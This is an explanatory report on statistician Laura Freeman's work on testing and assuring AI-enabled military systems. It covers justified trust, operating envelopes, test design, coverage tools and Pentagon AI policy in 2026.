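# Laura Freeman on trustworthy AI, justified trust and human-machine teaming in defense

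## Who Laura Freeman is and what military testers mean by trust

Laura Freeman is a statistician and the deputy director of the Virginia Tech National Security Institute, a university center that does research for the US defense, intelligence and homeland security agencies. She has spent most of her career in test and evaluation (T&E), which means collecting data on how a system performs and using it to judge whether the system does what its users need. In recent years she has worked on how to test military systems that contain artificial intelligence, and on how far test results justify relying on them. She argues that people should rely on these systems only as far as the evidence supports.

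### Career

Freeman's published CV (2022) lists three degrees from Virginia Tech: a bachelor's in aerospace engineering (2005), a master's in statistics (2006) and a doctorate in statistics (2010). Her doctoral thesis dealt with reliability data from designed experiments, in which the experimenter deliberately varies the conditions to learn when and why things fail. While still a student, she worked with NASA on fatigue tests for carbon fiber strands. Such tests are slow and costly, and the analyst often has only a handful of failures to study. The shortage of data is worse in tests of AI systems.

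After working briefly at the contractor SAIC, Freeman spent 2010 to 2019 at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center that works for the Pentagon. She became assistant director of its Operational Evaluation Division in 2014 and built a team of statisticians, psychologists and engineers there. In 2017 she and two IDA colleagues wrote *Users Are Part of the System*, a document on testing software.

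Much of that work was for the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. Freeman was the office's acting senior technical advisor in 2017–2018 according to her CV, or in 2018 according to *Laura Freeman*, a staff profile from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute. According to the profile, she reviewed test strategies, plans and reports for all the systems under the office's oversight. Her own test work over the decade included combat helmets, missiles, a tanker aircraft and the F-35 fighter.

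Freeman moved to Virginia Tech in 2019. In June 2022, the university announced her appointment as the institute's first deputy director (Virginia Tech, 2022). She still held the post in March 2026, according to a speaker biography from the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA), whose journal she edited from 2020 to 2024. She is also the link between DOT&E and the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a federally funded university research center, according to SERC's *Laura Freeman*.

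Judging by the titles in her CV, Freeman published mostly on reliability, test design and particular weapons through 2019, and mostly on machine learning from 2020. Grants she led in those years include $750,000 for test research on Project Maven, the Pentagon's early program for applying machine learning to drone video, and $110,000 for metrics of how well people and software agents work as a team.

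### Testing a sonar, and testing a system that learns

Testing a submarine's sonar is a good example of military testers' ordinary work. In developmental testing, engineers first check whether the equipment meets its specification, for instance by playing a known sound and measuring the distance at which the sonar detects it. In operational testing, typical users run the system under realistic mission conditions. Sailors from the fleet sit at the consoles while another submarine tries not to be heard, and the testers record how long the crew takes to notice it. A sonar can meet its specification and still do badly at sea, because a tired operator may overlook a sound on the screen that the hardware has detected.

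Testers cannot try every situation, so they choose which ones to test. Suppose they care about four conditions: a loud or quiet target, near or far, in shallow or deep water, with a new or experienced crew. That makes 16 combinations. If the testers run each one once, they can compare the eight runs against a quiet target with the eight against a loud one, and they can make the other three comparisons just as well from the same 16 runs. Statisticians call this kind of planning the design of experiments. It is Freeman's specialty. In 2014, she and two colleagues at IDA wrote a document on such a design for laboratory operational tests of the Navy's AN/BQQ-10 submarine sonar.

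A plan with so few tests depends on knowledge from outside the test. Physicists can model how sound travels through water, so testers can infer a good deal about the distances between two they have tested. Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, made this point about radar at a September 2022 workshop, which the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarizes. Frase argued that existing test designs can handle large numbers of variables, but are efficient only because testers already know so much about the system. For radar, testers could draw on 80 years of small changes, performance tests and operator experience, but they had almost no such history for AI.

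If the sonar uses a program that has learned from recordings to tell a submarine from a merchant ship or a whale, testers have much weaker grounds for filling the gaps between the cases they tried, because nobody wrote down the rules by which it decides. The program may do well on recordings from one ocean and badly in another, where the background noise is different. Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis, 2021) that testers can reach only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI system will operate, and that generalizing from the results is "difficult to impossible." Daniel Porter of IDA had already argued at a 2019 conference that, since testers cannot observe every situation, they should try to build a model of how the system makes decisions and confirm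 the underlying capabilities (Medlin, 2019, *Highlights from DATAWorks 2019*).

In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee on Air Force testing identified further difficulties. A fielded system may keep learning from new data, which makes earlier test results out of date. Its behavior is statistical, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Adversaries can attack the model itself. Because developers keep releasing updates, developmental and operational testing overlap. The committee's most basic concern was that testers often do not know what requirements to test against, since performance may keep changing as the system takes in data.

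### Trust and trustworthiness

In this field, trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system deserve that reliance, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust is justified when it rests on good evidence about the system for the use in question, and calibrated when it matches the system's abilities. These working definitions are consistent with the wider literature, and Freeman did not originate them.

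The sonar program can show how the terms differ. Suppose it labeled 95 of 100 sounds correctly in operational tests in the North Atlantic.

- **A good system trusted.** A crew that knows the test results relies on the program in the North Atlantic and double-checks the labels on which lives depend. Its trust is both justified and calibrated.
- **A good system distrusted.** Another crew in the same waters ignores the program because an earlier version raised false alarms. The program is as trustworthy as before, but the crew's trust is too low and it loses the benefit.
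- **A bad system trusted.** The Navy sends the first boat to a shallow coastal sea, where the program gets half its labels wrong, and the crew goes on believing it. Nothing in the software has changed. The boat has left the program's operating envelope, the range of conditions within which its performance is known from data.
- **A good system trusted for a bad reason.** A third crew relies on the program in the North Atlantic to exactly the right degree, but only because the captain admired the manufacturer's demonstration. Its trust is calibrated by luck and has no justification.

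Trust that was right only by luck can be wrong when conditions change. A captain who relies on test data from the North Atlantic has a reason to be wary off the coast, because the data came from different waters, while one who relies on the memory of a good demonstration has no such reason. Pinelis's slides pair over-trust with "misuse" and under-trust with "disuse," and list understanding the system's envelope under the same heading.

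Justified trust can also be miscalibrated, because sound evidence sometimes misleads. A program that is right nine times in ten has about a 12 percent chance of labeling 20 test sounds without a mistake (0.9 to the 20th power). A crew that had seen only that perfect score could justifiably trust the program a little too much. Larger tests make misleading results less likely but can't rule them out.

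More trust is not the goal in itself. At the 2022 workshop, Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented an experiment in which people got a better view of the information behind an automated system's suggestions. They trusted the system less and became better at telling when it was wrong.

### The call for "justified confidence"

Defense documents often speak of "justified confidence" where others would say justified trust. The National Academies committee quoted a prominent example, the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission said that justified confidence in AI systems working among people and other machines depends on "assurances that they will perform as intended." It judged traditional T&E inefficient at supplying those assurances and called for an entirely new type. It recommended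 that each military service test systems continuously, from the writing of requirements through maintenance, and monitor them in use.

The committee endorsed the recommendation but was less ready to start afresh, holding that the systems engineering principles behind 75 years of Air Force testing apply equally to AI and are the right place to begin. The disagreement is smaller than the wording suggests, because continuous testing changes when and how often testers collect data but not most of the reasoning they use to draw conclusions from it. A talk Freeman gave in August 2021 suggests that she also sees a use for established methods. It covered using designed experiments, the method of the sonar example, to investigate and improve the robustness of machine learning.

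Jennie Hwang, co-chair of the 2022 workshop's planning committee, observed that the word "confidence" suggests an intangible feeling. She argued that justified confidence in AI has to cover software, hardware, data, computing, communication and human integration together. The Air Force committee also wanted developers to devise measures of user trust and justified confidence during design, and testers to apply those measures before and after a system enters service.

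### Talks and panels

Many of Freeman's public talks on testing AI survive only as titles. The list below omits most of her earlier talks on reliability and test design. Entries with no source listed come from her CV.

- **March 2018.** Freeman co-chaired DATAWorks, a yearly workshop on defense and aerospace testing. It grew partly out of the Science of Test Workshop, as Wojton, Pinelis and Freeman (2018), in *DATAWorks 2018 Focuses on Rigorous Statistical Approaches*, recount, and Freeman had been a founding co-chair of that workshop in 2016.
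- **April 2019.** She gave a joint DATAWorks keynote with Peter Parker of NASA on statistical engineering for emerging challenges. Slides and a recording exist. Medlin prints two remarks from the keynote, one of them a call to combine data-driven methods with domain knowledge, without saying which speaker made them.
- **October 2019.** She briefed staff and faculty at West Point on statistical methods in defense testing, according to Amstat News' *SDNS Speaker Travels to West Point* (2020).
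- **August 2020.** She was an invited speaker in a seminar series run by the statistical software company JMP, on demystifying machine learning and AI for the defense community.
- **November 2020.** She spoke at the SERC research review on testing autonomous intelligent agents.
- **August 2021.** The talk on designed experiments and machine learning took place at the Joint Statistical Meetings. The CV gives the title alone.
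- **September 2021.** She sat on two panels at the ITEA symposium, one on T&E for systems with AI and machine learning and one on the T&E workforce. Only the titles survive.
- **October 2021.** She gave an invited talk, "Theoretical Issues in T&E of Artificial Intelligence," at a workshop of the Military Operations Research Society. Again only the title survives, which is a pity, since no other talk on the list promises so much on the theory.
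- **October 29, 2021.** SERC held an online talk on progress in testing AI. The main speaker was Pinelis, and the slides are hers. Freeman's name and posts appear on a slide just before the talk begins, which suggests that she hosted or introduced it.
- **November 2022.** She was a speaker at a systems engineering conference of the National Defense Industrial Association. NDIA's *Dr. Laura Freeman* (2022) consists of a biography and gives no title for the talk.
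- **Undated.** She was due to moderate a session on bias in technology and AI, according to the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *CCI Symposium Tech Talk*, an announcement from a Virginia research network. It gives no year, but it calls her deputy director, a post she took up in 2022.
- **November 2023 and November 2024.** She presented work on digital methods for T&E at two more SERC research reviews, and slides from both are public.
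- **March 18, 2026.** ITEA's *AI in Test & Evaluation Forum*, a conference program, lists her as a panelist on "T&E Transformation," with a moderator from DOT&E.

The organizers of the 2026 panel planned to discuss how testing could become a continuous source of learning instead of a final gate, and how guardrails and Bayesian models, which update an estimate as new data come in, might build confidence in AI. Their description is not evidence of what Freeman said. A position paper from June 2025 is a better guide to her recent thinking, though it is joint work. In it, Freeman, Robert and Wojton (2025) argue that T&E methods must change to deal with generative AI, whose outputs can be biased or invented and can differ from one run to the next.

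## What Freeman says makes an AI system trustworthy

"We need to understand how the algorithms work and when they break," Freeman said at a 2019 workshop on "Trustworthy AI" in Arlington, Virginia, according to Virginia Tech's December report, *Assurance in artificial intelligence becomes focus of Commonwealth Cyber Initiative workshop* (2019). She wanted that understanding before anyone fielded a system that could affect human safety. The workshop brought together more than two dozen experts from seven universities in the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative (CCI) to plan joint research on AI assurance, which is work across an AI system's life to show that it performs as intended and what risks it carries.

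By this standard, a system with serious weaknesses can still be fit for use if its users know what they are, and it may be less dangerous than a system with a better average score whose weaknesses are unknown.

Freeman went further in an undated interview, Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *CCI Researchers Building Trust in AI*. She said AI would stay limited to Netflix suggestions and computer chess "until we can assure it to a level where we trust AI." The interview most likely took place between mid-2021 and mid-2022, because it cites a survey paper from 2021, describes a later book as unfinished, and gives the title Freeman held before she became deputy director in June 2022. It also mentions a Northern Virginia Technology Council event on AI, probably the summit held from May 10 to 13, 2021 (Northern Virginia Technology Council, 2021).

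In the same interview, Freeman said that fairness, bias and ethics all matter to trust, as does explaining how an algorithm reaches its conclusions. She gave a military example in which people now watch screens for signs of trouble, such as a coup, and an algorithm could spot these and alert them.

The unfinished book became *AI Assurance* (Batarseh and Freeman, 2023), which brings together methods for testing AI systems from many contributors. Feras Batarseh, a Virginia Tech researcher, is Freeman's most frequent co-author on the subject. The book includes literature reviews on bias, explanation and outlier detection, according to the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative's *CCI researchers write book on trusting artificial intelligence* (2023). Its main fields of application are economics, health care, engineering, agriculture and technology policy, but not defense, where Freeman had spent most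 of her career.

### Two definitions and two invented classifiers

*Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance* (Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh, 2021) defines AI assurance as a process that covers every stage of engineering. It should ensure that a system's outcomes are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layperson, ethical in context, unbiased and fair. The wording comes from *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021), which reviewed more than 200 papers and scored each method on ten yes-or-no criteria. The survey found much work on explaining AI decisions, but only a few papers on trustworthy, fair or safe AI, and few formal methods.

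"Ensure" is a strong word for what testers do. In the abstract of their 2021 adoption paper, Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh also refer to assurances that an algorithm will perform "without failure," which no finite set of tests can support. A few lines later, they describe the work as quantifying capabilities and the associated risks, which testers can do. *The Path to Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, a 2022 paper that Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues wrote with researchers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, still uses "guarantees" but explains the term as measured capabilities and risks.

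The adoption paper defines trustworthiness as confidence that an algorithm's decision is reliable and would pass the Turing test, meaning that a human user could have produced the same outcome. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang treat the test as the natural starting point for the history of AI testing.

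One difficulty is that the wider field treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, while confidence is something the user has. The comparison with humans is a bigger problem, as a hypothetical example with two target classifiers shows. Suppose that trained analysts label 100 images of missile launchers as real or decoy, and get 85 right.

- **The classifier with strange cues.** This program gets 97 right by using a faint pattern of heat in the ground, which no analyst would look at. It is more reliable than the analysts on these images. Whether a human "could have" produced its answers depends on the reading. Any analyst could have written "decoy," but then every possible answer passes. If a competent analyst must have been likely to reach the answer, the program fails on the very images where it beats people.
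- **The classifier with human mistakes.** This program gets 85 right and goes wrong on the same 15 images as the analysts. Nobody could tell its answers from a person's, so it passes the human comparison perfectly. It is also worthless as a second opinion. If its mistakes were independent of an analyst's, both would be wrong on about 2 images in 100 (0.15 times 0.15). Because they share their mistakes, both are wrong on 15, and their agreement gives a commander false comfort.

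The comparison with humans has some merit, because a cue that no person would use may be an accident of the test site, and an analyst can't easily check it. But testers can address that worry directly by photographing launchers and decoys on other ground and at other hours, which would show whether the program's accuracy collapses and under what conditions.

The reliability half of the definition mostly determines whether a system counts as trustworthy, but it doesn't set how reliable the system must be. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh acknowledge that an error that hardly matters in a revenue forecast could be disastrous in a surgical robot or a bomber. Freeman's workshop remark is a better guide than the formal definition because it leads to useful questions about both classifiers without requiring either to resemble a person.

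### The argument from assurance to adoption

The 2021 paper opens with the claim that wide adoption of AI will require developers to assure users that it performs as intended. The interview has the same idea in plainer words. Set out in steps, which is a reconstruction and not Freeman's own layout, the argument runs:

1. People will not rely on AI for serious tasks unless they trust it.
2. Their trust should rest on evidence about the system.
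3. Assurance supplies that evidence.
4. Therefore assurance enables adoption.

One objection to the opening premise is that people often use tools they do not trust. A soldier may have orders to use one, and a general may adopt one for fear that an enemy will do so first. Freeman could reply that using a tool is different from relying on it, since a crew ordered to run the sonar program can still ignore every alarm. That reply works, but it narrows the argument to whether people act on a system's output, and an organization can buy and install a great deal of AI before that question comes up.

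In war, waiting for evidence before trusting a system can do harm. A drone defense that works half the time may save lives if it is fielded while testers are still studying it. That is a good reason to accept weaker evidence when the alternative is worse, but a commander still needs some evidence that the defense works even half the time.

This premise is also the weakest part of the argument, because it describes how people should form their trust, while the conclusion depends on how they actually will. If people trust a system because it writes fluently or because a superior likes it, adoption can go ahead without assurance.

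Batarseh, Freeman and Huang judge standard software checks inadequate for systems that learn and adapt. They propose continuing assurance throughout a system's life, and the 2021 paper accordingly ends its six-step framework with monitoring. Abdul Rahman, one of its authors, also directed a CCI testbed where, according to VCU's *CCI AI Testbed Overview*, users could check their trust in an algorithm before it spread. These efforts make it plausible that assurance can supply the evidence for a narrow system with a defined job, but this is much less certain for a general-purpose model that users can ask to do almost anything.

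The strong version of the conclusion is that serious adoption cannot happen without assurance, which Freeman's remark about Netflix and chess implies if taken literally. The weak version is that assurance makes adoption quicker, wider or safer.

### Military adoption did not wait

Events in 2026 count heavily against the strong version. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The Department of War (2026) set out to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. He also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding AI with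 "imperfect alignment."

By February 2026, the department had counted 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported that officials acknowledged AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The Pentagon was also using commercial models for classified work, which it planned to shift from one supplier to others, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The military had also pushed to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

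Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that that supplier, Anthropic, had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon's most public break with an AI product that year therefore began with a dispute over the terms of use rather than poor test results.

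Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a count of uses does not show how much anyone relied on the results, and much of the activity may be office work. Testers may also have assured some of the systems in secret. Still, Freeman's remark failed as a forecast. Use on classified networks and in combat operations goes far beyond chess and film suggestions, and a policy that treats testing as a blocker is hard to reconcile with the idea that adoption must wait for testing.

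It is more convincing as advice. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, has said the department historically deployed too little AI. If distrust was part of the cause, better evidence might have helped. In September 2025, Freeman's institute held a symposium on the related idea that governance can enable adoption and need not constrain it, though Virginia Tech's announcement, *NSI Symposium*, does not name her.

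Hegseth and Freeman disagree about whether testing slows adoption or helps it. Both can be right over different periods, because testing delays a system's first use, but a bad failure in the field can end its use altogether. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods for high-security AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego feared that speed would take priority over assurance. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if new rules on autonomous weapons compressed testing.

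### Seven themes and five principles

Before proposing a framework, Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh drew seven themes from US agency documents on AI: alignment with the agency's mission, grounding in scientific knowledge, explainability, fairness, reliability and robustness, ethics, and trustworthiness. The trustworthiness theme covers matters such as integrity, human-centered use and respect for the law. *Enabling AI Adoption through Assurance* (Chandrasekaran, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022), a conference tutorial that Freeman co-wrote, also lists trustworthiness as one of six goals for AI, alongside explainability, safety, security, fairness and ethics.

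The Pentagon has its own list of five principles for the ethical use of AI, adopted in February 2020 (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). They closely follow proposals from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. The 2021 paper's reference list includes the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy but not these principles, and Freeman is not known to have compared the two lists. The comparison below is therefore this report's, not Freeman's.

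| Principle | What it asks for | Closest theme in the 2021 paper | What testing can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain answerable for AI | Ethics | Cannot settle who answers for a decision |
| Equitable | The department works to minimize unintended bias | Fairness | Informs: shows whether errors fall unevenly |
| Traceable | Staff understand the system and can audit its data and design | Explainability | Informs: shows whether an auditor can reconstruct a decision |
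| Reliable | The system has defined uses and is safe, secure and effective in them | Reliability and robustness | Measures: gives failure rates for those uses |
| Governable | People can notice unintended behavior and shut the system off | None; trustworthiness comes nearest | Informs: shows whether shutdown works, and how fast |

Reliability is the principle closest to what testers ordinarily do. They can run the launcher classifier under the conditions it is intended for, count its mistakes and state how uncertain the count is.

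Assessing equity takes judgment as well as measurement. Suppose the classifier mistakes civilian trucks for launchers twice as often in one region as in another. A test can reveal the gap, but someone has to decide whether it is tolerable and what to do about it. This fits the account of assurance Freeman gave in the interview, where she described choosing a goal, defining dimensions such as bias by race or gender, collecting data and repeating the process.

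Testers can also run trials of traceability and governability. They can hand an auditor the classifier's records and ask why it labeled a certain truck a launcher. They can have operators try to shut the system down 50 times, with communications working and with communications cut, and time each attempt. These trials can't show whether a commander under pressure will choose to shut it down. None of the seven themes in the 2021 paper covers shutdown, which is a real gap for anyone applying the paper to weapons.

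Law and the chain of command determine who is responsible when an AI system contributes to a death. Suppose the classifier labels a truck a launcher and a strike kills the driver. Test records may show that the program had a known weakness with such trucks and that somebody fielded it anyway. That evidence matters to an inquiry, but it does not settle whether the commander, the program manager or the manufacturer must answer for the death. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from June 2026, would require the Pentagon to identify an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI had contributed.

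### Warfighter trust and the principles' status in 2026

In June 2022 the Pentagon issued the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a plan for putting the principles into practice. Warfighter trust is one of its six main tenets. The Pentagon aims to build that trust through training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. This approach is close to Freeman's argument that trust should rest on evidence. No comment by Freeman on the plan has been found, and the resemblance does not show that she influenced it.

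The principles still had official standing in October 2026, when GAO wrote that Responsible AI is the department's approach to carrying them out and aims to speed adoption within lawful and ethical limits. GAO also found problems with staffing and collaboration. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles. The June memorandum ordered a new version of the directive, which could keep or drop that requirement.

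In January, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" AI that the department employs securely and within the law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said. His strategy memorandum does not name or repeal the five principles, but it orders the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy, which includes the principles, into line with the new strategy.

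That office also oversaw Responsible AI. In November 2026, after President Trump ordered a rebranding, outside experts were asking its successor, the Super Intelligence Office, to publish the kind of information the old office used to supply (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The Senate bill would guard against unannounced changes by holding weapons to the principles and the 2022 plan as they stood on January 1, 2025, and by requiring the Pentagon to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect.

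## How test evidence can justify trust

Policy can require AI to be reliable, but testers need a way to check whether it is, and Freeman looked to statistics for one. According to JMP's *Mission-Critical Advanced Statistics for the Defense Community*, she explained in a 2020 keynote for a defense audience how statistical thinking could help the military use AI in a way that is secure, resilient, transparent and explainable.

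Thinking statistically about a test means treating its result as one of many that the same process could have produced. When an engineer reports that a program labeled 95 percent of images correctly, a statistician will also want to know what conditions the images came from and how much the score would change with a different set. This approach suits resilience better than security, because an enemy searches for an input that fools the program rather than picking one at random.

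In *Test and Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Freeman wanted AI decisions to be testable, repeatable and auditable, and wanted testers to understand how systems fail and how to limit the damage. She described T&E as a process for AI assurance, which she defined there as certifying that algorithms work as intended and contain no vulnerabilities, planted or accidental. That standard is too ambitious, as is "without failure" in the 2021 adoption paper. One of the article's ten proposed themes for changing testing, a risk-based framework, is more realistic because testers who can't rule out every failure can still look first for the ones that would do the most harm.

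### The six-step framework

*Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance*, a 2021 paper by Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh, sets out six steps: (1) define, (2) measure, (3) characterize and add context, (4) plan strategy, (5) execute and analyze, and (6) monitor and improve. The steps resemble a routine factories use to improve quality (define, measure, analyze, improve, control), and the paper cites a guide to that routine.

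Suppose, for example, that the Army wants a classifier to label each vehicle in a drone's video of a road as military or civilian.

Buyers define the system by deciding which organization it serves, what problem it should solve, what type of AI the problem requires, how the AI fits with existing science and engineering, and which goals, such as fairness or explainability, take priority. For the road classifier, testers most need to know the mission: which roads, in what weather, and who will act on the labels.

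The measuring step covers algorithm performance, security, trustworthiness, explainability and ethicality. Only performance is close to a simple count, and even there Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh note that false alarms and misses may deserve different weights. If the classifier labels a bus full of civilians as military, it could get them killed, while a missed army truck may do little harm. Later lists are much longer. MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), which cites the 2021 paper for the origin of the term "AI assurance", names 66 specific needs in 11 categories. No test program can pursue all 66 equally, so the choices made in the first step matter a great deal.

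To characterize the road classifier, testers first work out which conditions could change how well it performs. Weather is an obvious candidate, and the 2021 paper lists seasonal weather and geography among the difficulties of assuring AI. The testers then plan how many trials to run in each condition, run them and analyze the errors by condition. They keep collecting data after the Army fields the system. Test programs have traditionally ended at that point, but Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh argue that AI makes it more important to continue.

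### What fog does to a 5 percent error rate

Suppose, still as an illustration, that the testers run 300 trials and the classifier makes 15 errors.

| Weather | Trials | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 280 | 7 | 2.5% | about 1% to 5% |
| Fog | 20 | 8 | 40% | about 19% to 64% |
| All trials | 300 | 15 | 5% | about 3% to 8% |

The interval is the range of true error rates that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for fog is wide because the testers ran only 20 trials in fog.

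The overall error rate of 5 percent is a fair forecast for a mission with the same weather as the test, which was foggy about 7 percent of the time. On a mission that is half fog, the expected error rate is half of the 2.5 percent rate in clear weather plus half of the 40 percent rate in fog, or about 21 percent. Counting only the uncertainty in the fog error rate, the true rate for that mission could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent.

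By the best estimate, a commander who can tolerate one error in ten could use the classifier on missions with up to about 20 percent fog. If the true error rate in fog is at the top of its interval, that limit falls to about 12 percent. The 300 trials therefore justify trusting the classifier in clear weather and distrusting it in fog, a difference that a single verdict on its trustworthiness would hide. Another 80 fog trials with the same error rate would narrow the fog interval to about 30 to 50 percent, but they are worth running only if there is a need to fly in fog.

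All these intervals assume that the trials are independent. If the 20 fog trials took place on one road on one morning, they provide much less evidence about fog in general than the table suggests.

The operating envelope of this classifier includes clear weather, where the testers know it does well. Fog is at the edge because they know it does badly there, but only roughly how badly. Snow is outside because they have no data on it. The envelope marks what testers know, and the commander still has to decide what error rate is acceptable within it. Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh define envelopes by the outside factors that affect the data a model works with, so a dirty lens, like snow, could take the classifier out of its envelope.

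The problem also occurs in real tests. The Systems Engineering Research Center's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020) describes a program trained to detect aircraft on about 22,000 images of Southern California. When researchers tried it on about 10,000 images of Northern California, its performance dropped significantly, which few people would have expected from a change of location within one state.

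### Finding the edges of the envelope

DOT&E sponsored much of the work on this problem under Freeman's direction. She was a principal investigator on a multi-university program that began in September 2022, though other researchers carried out many of the individual studies. In the first year the team produced 17 reports and publications, two software tools and a framework for assessing risk across an AI system's life, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023). The center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) counts 71 publications and products from the second year, including briefings and workshops.

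One of the tools, CODEX, measures which combinations of conditions a dataset contains. Suppose the road classifier might be used in clear weather or fog, by day or night, over desert or forest. These conditions form 12 pairs, such as fog at night. Four test flights (clear day desert, clear day forest, clear night desert, foggy day desert) cover nine of them. The missing pairs are fog at night, fog over forest and night over forest. One more flight, over forest on a foggy night, would cover all three, so five flights would cover every pair without testing all eight combinations of weather, time and terrain.

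The saving grows quickly as conditions are added. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023), a report Freeman co-wrote, cites earlier studies in which combinations of six or fewer inputs were enough to trigger most failures in ordinary software. It is less clear whether learned models fail in the same way. Testers also have to divide continuous conditions such as visibility into bins, and there is no rule for where to put the boundaries. Coverage measures only which combinations appear in the data, so a single foggy night flight fills a gap in the table without revealing much about the error rate on foggy nights.

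Coverage is useful only if testers pick the conditions that matter. Freeman's team first developed a method for finding those conditions for Project Maven, where the data were restricted, then repeated the experiment on public satellite images of aircraft. The researchers trained 31 detectors, leaving one kind of image out of each training set, such as all those from one type of landscape. They then compared the detectors' performance on images with and without the missing feature. They automated the repeated training and testing with software called a test harness.

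Image sharpness, landscape and hour of day had significant effects on all three measures of performance. Season affected only recall, the share of real aircraft that a detector finds. The team also added a random label unrelated to the images. Leaving out one of its values made no significant difference, which suggests that the method was not simply finding patterns in noise. A related analysis in CODEX showed more erratic performance on combinations missing from the training data, as the idea of an operating envelope would predict.

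These results are useful but limited to small image detectors, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center calls the harness "rudimentary" and tied to particular models. The method leaves out one condition at a time, and testing larger combinations of conditions this way would soon require too many models to train.

### From the model to the fielded system

A classifier that works on a laboratory computer may fail on a drone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore divide testing into three stages: the model as a component, the integrated system at deployment, and the system after deployment.

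Testers often lack correct answers to compare a component's outputs with, but two methods can find faults without them. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should not affect the answer. If a classifier's label for a picture changes from "truck" to "bus" when the picture is slightly darkened, the classifier has a fault. In differential testing, they give the same picture to several models and investigate disagreements. Both methods miss consistent errors. Metamorphic testing does not catch a model that calls every truck a bus, and differential testing does not catch a mistake that all the models share.

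In the second stage, testers look for faults that appear when components are combined. Another study in the DOT&E program simulated a lens, a camera and a classifier. When researchers damaged pixels, dimmed the image or changed the resolution, the classifier's performance changed even though its code had not. Engineers may also compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and it is hard to tell an acceptable loss of accuracy from a new defect. This stage has been studied much less than component testing, which is a problem for DOT&E because it deals with whole systems.

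Simulations can make the early stages cheaper. A team in the same program tested an autonomous vehicle's vision in driving simulations of varying realism, choosing each test by weighing the computing it required against how much uncertainty it would remove. This method took 17 tests and 1.61 units of computing to reach the same low level of uncertainty that the most realistic simulation alone reached with 10 tests and 4.34 units. The saving of about 63 percent depends on estimates of how well each less realistic simulation represents the real thing, and the researchers had not yet tried the method on a realistic military purchase.

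### When the model changes

Suppose the maker of the road classifier releases a new version to fix the fog problem. The testers run 20 new fog trials and count 2 errors. They estimate an error rate of 10 percent if they discard the old data, but 25 percent (10 errors in 40 trials) if they pool the old and new data.

Bayesian methods let the testers give old trials partial weight. For example, they might count each one as half a trial, which gives 6 errors in 30, or 20 percent. (A full analysis would also include a starting assumption and an interval.) The weight should depend on what changed. The old fog trials remain almost fully relevant after an update to the map display, but have little relevance after retraining on thousands of foggy images. The testers should set the weight before they see the new results, because a program manager who wants the system fielded has a reason to prefer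 whichever weight gives the lower error rate.

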